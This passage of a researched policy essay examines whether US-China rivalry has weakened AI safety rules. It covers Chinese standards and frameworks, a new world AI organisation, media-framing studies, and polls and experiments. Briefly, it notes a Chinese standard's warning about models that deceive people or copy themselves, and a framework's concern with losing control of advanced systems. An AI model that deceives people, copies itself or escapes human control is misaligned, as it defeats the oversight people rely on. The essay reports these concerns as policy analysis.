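Carnegie's cycle can't separate the effects of China's technological confidence from those of its economy, because the two rose and fell together until 2025. It also shows little rivalry framing. The scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the final rules with a phrase common in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The phrase uses *anquan* to justify faster development but does not mention the United States.

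How much safety the public lost is also debatable. The draft's accuracy requirement might have reduced some harms, but much of the regulation concerned political content, and the duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values" remained in the final rules. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024), argued that China's recent AI legislation offers the public little protection and does more to help the industry.

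### Protecting chips and secrets

Rivalry seems to have shifted some rules toward protecting the supply of hardware. TC260 published a draft technical standard for generative AI in October 2023, the month the United States tightened its chip controls. The final version, published in 2024, added a clause requiring companies to assess the security of their models' hardware supply chain, according to CSET. Companies that depend on American chips have good reason to worry about losing them, but checking their suppliers does not make their chatbots less dangerous.

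The same 2024 standard contained the warning about models that deceive people or copy themselves. When officials began turning it into a more authoritative national standard, their first draft left out such long-term risks. They gave no public reason linking the omission to the United States. CSET, which translated the finished standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" within China's own AI industry.

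DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led to more protective measures. Carnegie cites reports that provincial officials began screening the company's investors, that some employees had to surrender their passports, and that leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. These restrictions guard secrets from a rival, but they may make safety harder to improve because researchers who cannot travel have fewer chances to compare findings with foreign colleagues.

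### Guidance on catastrophic risks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024. In the introduction, the committee said it had written the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China had announced in October 2023. The initiative called for testing AI according to its level of risk and supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

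A second version followed in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it went considerably further on three subjects:

- criminals could adapt freely published models for malicious purposes;
- terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so developers should keep sensitive material out of training data;
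- people could lose control of advanced systems, so humans should keep the final decision and have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

The framework is not binding, but TC260 has turned parts of the first version into standards, including some on labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer think this process is likely to be faster in China than in the United States. They also think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk.

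Rivalry did not stop the committee from adding these warnings, and there is little sign that it inspired them. The CAC, which oversees TC260, has a more domestic motive. It has had to share AI policy with the state planning agency since 2023, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that annual updates keep it influential. The Party also has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls.

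Foreign examples may also have helped bring about a Chinese AI safety body. After Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes, prominent Western scientists urged China to do the same. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the Chinese counterpart to those institutes. A wish to match the Americans could have made officials more willing to support it. But another Carnegie Endowment (2025) article traces the association to years of work by well-connected advocates, including the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and to worries that a few Chinese scientists had raised in the late 2010s.

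### The general law that has not arrived

In June 2023, China announced plans for a general AI law, with a first draft expected in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Carnegie reports that the government then delayed the law as part of the same shift toward economic growth that had softened the chatbot rules. Competition with the United States therefore probably contributed to the delay, along with the economy.

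Lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law instead, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article introduced no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. In May 2026 the State Council made speeding up comprehensive AI legislation part of its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November an official of the state planning agency repeated the plan to speed up legislation and added that China would set safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. China still had no national AI law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

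Chinese lawyers defend the delay in passing a general AI law without mentioning America. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University argue that hospitals, factories and social media need different rules, and that a general law should wait until regulators have learned from those rules. This is a respectable legal argument, but they also want legislators to focus for now on removing barriers to AI development, which is close to what American companies ask of Congress.

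### What a participant said in Shanghai

Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China trying to advocate safety guardrails.

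A Chinese official who proposes a limit on AI has to explain why China should accept it when the Americans have just announced that they intend to dominate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues more generally in *Beyond the AI Race* that in a race "speed becomes the priority", and policymakers find it hard to propose cooperation without seeming to give something up. Abiri also believes that competitive logic restrains regulation in both countries.

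The Shanghai account is thin evidence. It comes from one unnamed person through Sacks, who herself criticizes the rivalry framing. That person, a Chinese participant talking to an American, also had some reason to blame American policy. The account doesn't identify a dropped rule, and the general law had stalled well before the Action Plan. Two months after the conference, TC260 published its stronger warnings about loss of control. The advocates may have found it easier to win non-binding guidance than binding limits, which would fit both the account and the record.

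Other specialists Transformer interviewed give reasons to think American rhetoric matters less than the participant suggested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Party has long asked what AI can do for its "economic, political and social goals, five years from now". If so, Chinese leaders would have put growth ahead of strict rules whatever Washington said. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that spreading AI through existing industries suits China's strengths, and that it would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money to bet everything on computing power. A government with that strategy would naturally regulate applications first. Yet the rivalry partly caused the chip shortage, so American policy may have affected China's priorities more than American speeches did.

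### A world organisation in Shanghai

At the same conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Membership had reached 38 by August, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (People's Daily, 2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November.

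Sceptics see China's support for global governance as a way to compete. Xi Jinping gave that view some support when he told the 2026 conference that AI should be a symphony and not "a solo performance by a single country". He also presented the organisation as a response to the Global South, where China wants customers and diplomatic support. China has offered 5,000 training places to developing countries, and its companies give away models that people have downloaded billions of times. In a paper for the UN that July, China insisted that countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology. That principle would help it resist foreign inspection and object to chip controls. Geopolitechs expected the CAC to keep its own system at home while the new organisation represented China and its allies abroad.

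The United States has treated the organisation as a competitor too. ChinaTechNews describes a draft State Department letter that would discourage 35 partner countries from joining overlapping projects, on the grounds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or the new organisation, and officials had not sent it by mid-August.

Some evidence also suggests that China's concern is sincere. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings that leading researchers gave in Chinese, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released its 2025 framework during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. In April 2025, the Party leadership spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from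 AI and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. China had also supported the idea of an international institution in 2023, almost two years before the Action Plan. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the new organisation a "natural development" of that initiative.

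Most of this evidence concerns what Chinese experts and officials fear, not why their government wants an international organisation. The government could be worried about losing control of AI and also want other countries to discuss the problem in Shanghai. China also had a practical reason to build its own forum, since it was outside the Global Partnership on AI and the Bletchley agreement on testing.

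Rivalry may therefore have helped create the organisation, as it helped bring the United States into the Global Partnership, but it is too early to count this as a gain for safety. The founding agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but published summaries mention no tests, no limits on dangerous models and no duty to report accidents. If Beijing agreed to let the organisation examine Chinese models, that would be better evidence of China's motives.

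## What text analysis and opinion surveys show

A single case can show whether someone cited the rivalry before a particular decision, but not how common the argument is or how often it changes minds. Researchers have looked for broader patterns by counting words in news articles, tweets and official documents, and by surveying thousands of people. The counts suggest that officials often talk about rivalry and safety together, and the surveys suggest that most American voters want rules even if the country loses its lead as a result. None of these studies measures whether rivalry framing changes what lawmakers do about safety.

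### How often people describe AI as a contest

*Mainframes*, a paper from the Georgetown think tank CSET, covers more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. Researchers searched them for descriptions of AI as a race between two or more actors, such as an "arms race", a "Sputnik moment" or a "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

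The researchers also recorded why writers and speakers used this language. Most wanted to explain the state of the world, while others wanted to motivate change or criticise the idea of a race. The Americans who most often used it to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. That fits the record of companies citing China when they lobby against AI laws, but the count doesn't show whether anyone succeeded.

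*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, covered many more outlets. It found 125,567 articles about AI among 7.9 million from 325 news sources between 2012 and 2020. It compared competition with three other themes: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. In 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined, but in only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, because most coverage used none of the four themes.

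Even that small figure probably overstates how much journalists wrote about rivalry between countries. The search matched mentions of AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "competition", so it also caught articles about companies competing for customers. The matching articles named Google more often than any other organisation, and three press-release services supplied about 30 percent of the matches. Both studies end before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so they can't show how the press describes AI now.

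In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted from 2017 to 2019 and used lists of keywords to sort them by subject. (Daniel Schiff is a Purdue political scientist, not the senator behind the MONITOR Act.) The share about geopolitical competition rose from around zero to around a quarter, while the share about ethics, which included bias, human rights and safety, rose from almost nothing to about half. So talk of rivalry didn't displace talk of AI's harms, at least on Twitter.

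Schiff then checked whether members were following the public or the press. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI, members posted roughly 22 percent more tweets about it than their average. For members' tweets about competition, he found no significant link with either the public or *The New York Times*. He suggests that members may have picked up the theme from military and foreign-policy experts. But they posted only 187 tweets about competition in three years, too few to rule out a modest public influence.

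*Looking through a policy window*, a study of 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020, found that advocates of AI ethics had won a lot of attention in policy debates, but that ethical language often failed to become specific policy. Officials mostly added it to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals. This could be because rivalry crowded out safety provisions or because agencies found ethics hard to turn into rules.

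### Threats and risks in official documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) read a smaller set of texts more closely. They chose 25 "speech acts", meaning statements by people or institutions with the standing to shape how others see AI, from US government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the news media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted the codes and noted which appeared together.

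The researchers use securitization theory to distinguish two ways of talking about danger. Threat language names an urgent danger, often an enemy, and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language describes harms that might happen and calls for precautions. This distinction resembles the one between rivalry and hazard framing but doesn't match it exactly. For example, the researchers class a well-known 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI as threat language, although it doesn't mention a rival.

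Two government documents show the contrast:

| Share of all coded passages | Biden's executive order of 2023 | Report of the National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |

The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mission largely determines which language it uses. They also noticed more threat language in documents from Trump's first term and more risk language under Biden, but consider that evidence inconclusive. They selected the 25 texts themselves, so their percentages may not represent the language used across Washington.

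Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells measure language in this study, and they argue for their policy conclusions rather than test them. They recommend treating AI as a risk to manage through ordinary regulation, which they expect to produce more lasting cooperation. They accept that security measures can help other countries too, since guarding model weights against China also keeps the weights from terrorists.

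Counting codes can't show which approach produces better safety provisions. The commission used a lot of military language but wanted the Pentagon to do more testing. Biden's order was full of regulatory language, but its reporting requirement relied on a defence law. The two researchers point out that aviation and drug companies face similar requirements without any talk of national security, which is a good argument for an ordinary AI law.

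### What "safety" means in three sets of laws

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used software to compare official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They built semantic networks, which are maps of the words that tend to appear near each other. The software moves a window of 15 words through the text and records which words share it. It then gives each pair a score:

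score = log₂ [*P*(both) ÷ (*P*(first) × *P*(second))] ÷ −log₂ *P*(both)

Here *P* is the share of windows that contain a given word, or both words. A score of 0 means the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10 percent of windows. By chance, both would appear in 1 percent. If both actually appear in 5 percent, the score is 2.32 ÷ 4.32, or about 0.54.

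| Texts | Words most closely tied to "safety" | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health; security | 0.52; 0.32 |
| United States | Robustness; reliability | 0.38; 0.34 |
| China (*anquan*) | Stability; evaluation or testing | 0.24; 0.23 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word but regulate different things. European officials worry about a product that might injure someone, American officials about a system that might fail, and Chinese officials about a service that might disturb social order. If they are right, governments could sign a statement on "AI safety" and still struggle to agree on a test, even if they were not rivals.

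The American result is fragile because "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just 15 windows of the American texts, the number a single mention of each word would produce. The European result is much firmer, since "health" appears 83 times. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that officials may not enforce rules as written.

Their study contains little about rivalry in particular. They argue that geopolitical competition can't fully explain why AI rules differ, but their published tables contain no words for rivalry, and they name only a few of the documents they used. They suggest another possible reason for weak international agreements, but they don't test how much it matters compared with rivalry.

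### An arms-race message that changed little

Experiments can get closer to cause and effect, because researchers decide at random who hears which argument. In January 2019, GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, published an experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an AI arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how the researchers gave some people no further message and others one of three short news articles:

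1. The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
2. An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
3. An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then considered two policy statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research or common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

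On average, people weakly agreed with both the statement on military investment and the one on cooperation. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, close to zero, so a person's view on one policy was almost no help in predicting their view on the other. But only 29 percent of the people who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

Only the message with Musk's warning clearly changed opinion. It lowered agreement with the military investment statement by 27 percent, and people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The message about staying ahead of China had little effect, even on support for cooperation. It's unclear why Musk's warning worked when Hawking's did not, because the two articles differed in both speaker and argument.

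The experiment is weaker evidence about rivalry framing than it first appears. Before showing any articles, the researchers told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Even participants who read no article had heard about the rivalry, so the results show only the effect of a further message. The cooperation statement also combined safety standards with joint research, and some people might have judged the two differently. Opinion may have changed since, because the experiment took place well before most Americans had used a chatbot.

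### What voters choose when they can't have both

More recently, pollsters have asked voters directly whether they would risk the American lead for stricter rules. Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the AI lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The article gives neither the percentages nor the exact question, so it's hard to tell how large the majority was or how the wording might have affected it.

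Other polls have had similar results. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In 2024, TIME had reported similar scepticism about an unregulated race. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) describes a poll with much the same result, although the artists' coalition that commissioned it wants AI rules.

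These forced-choice questions show which of two goals people prefer when they can't have both, but they don't measure the effect of the China argument. To measure that, a pollster would run a framing experiment, asking two randomly chosen groups about the same safety rule and mentioning China to only one. The difference between their answers would be the argument's effect.

Comparing separate polls gives only weak evidence of how mentioning China affects opinion. In a Gallup poll that didn't mention China in the choice it offered, 80 percent of adults wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. About 20 percent preferred speed in the Fox News poll. Its mention of China might explain the gap, but the two polls also used different questions and different groups of people, and 11 percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure.

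*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which support for federal oversight stayed between 59 and 78 percent across eight "framings". This survey also can't isolate the effect of wording, because its questions proposed different policies. For example, 71 percent of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59 percent supported federal national-security testing. Republicans supported the security version more than Democrats did, by 65 to 56 percent, but 72 percent of each party supported the general safety tests. If anything, this suggests that voters don't need a security argument to accept testing.

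Voters support rules but also care about the contest. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted both to maintain America's lead and to have stricter rules at home, even if the rules made American companies less competitive. That spring, 72 percent of the 2,000 Americans surveyed for RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10.

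Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found more moderate enthusiasm for American leadership in AI. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, and another 34 percent somewhat important. Only 12 percent thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead. Support for rules therefore probably doesn't come from confidence that the United States is ahead. People may be more willing to support rules that could put the country's lead at risk if they think it has already lost that lead.

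The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They showed people pairs of hypothetical AI policies with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. Across the seven countries, people chose policies that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. The difference in China was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Living in a leading AI power may make people less willing to share control, but the researchers did not vary what people heard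 about the rivalry, so the survey did not test the effect of that framing.

Public opinion therefore can't by itself explain why safety provisions get dropped. Voters seem able to want both a lead in AI and safety rules, and most choose the rules if they have to pick one. A politician who drops a rule because of China is probably responding to something other than public opinion, such as their own beliefs, advisers or lobbyists. Opinion could still matter in a weaker way, because polls like these show what people prefer but not whether they would vote against a senator who ignored their preferences.

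### Lawmakers and negotiators

At least one experiment has tested the competition argument on lawmakers. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. They sent six versions at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some legislators received a story, such as one about growing competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Others received expert information or only a description of the think tank.

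The researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered or attended. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent, according to the abstract of their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. In this experiment, mentioning China attracted no more attention than mentioning a wrongful arrest in the United States, which is some evidence against Samm Sacks's "open secret" that mentioning China gets anything done.

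But clicking a link doesn't show how a legislator would vote. A legislator might click out of curiosity or disagreement, and the emails didn't ask anyone to support or oppose a safety rule. State legislators also have little responsibility for foreign policy, so members of Congress might respond more strongly to a warning about China. Surveys of the public are a poor guide to either group. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and many politicians fit that description.

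A better experiment would show legislators the same bill, such as one requiring testing before release, with a randomly chosen argument. Some would read that testing would help China catch up, some that it would keep American AI ahead, and some an argument that doesn't mention China. Researchers could then compare support for the bill across the three groups, and later check whether the legislators voted as they said they would.

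None of these studies tests negotiators, who would be harder to study. Few people negotiate AI agreements between governments, they work largely in secret, and they follow instructions from leaders whom researchers cannot assign to hear different arguments. Researchers could ask former officials to negotiate a mock agreement after hearing different descriptions of the rivalry, but those officials would not answer to a president or face lobbying from companies.
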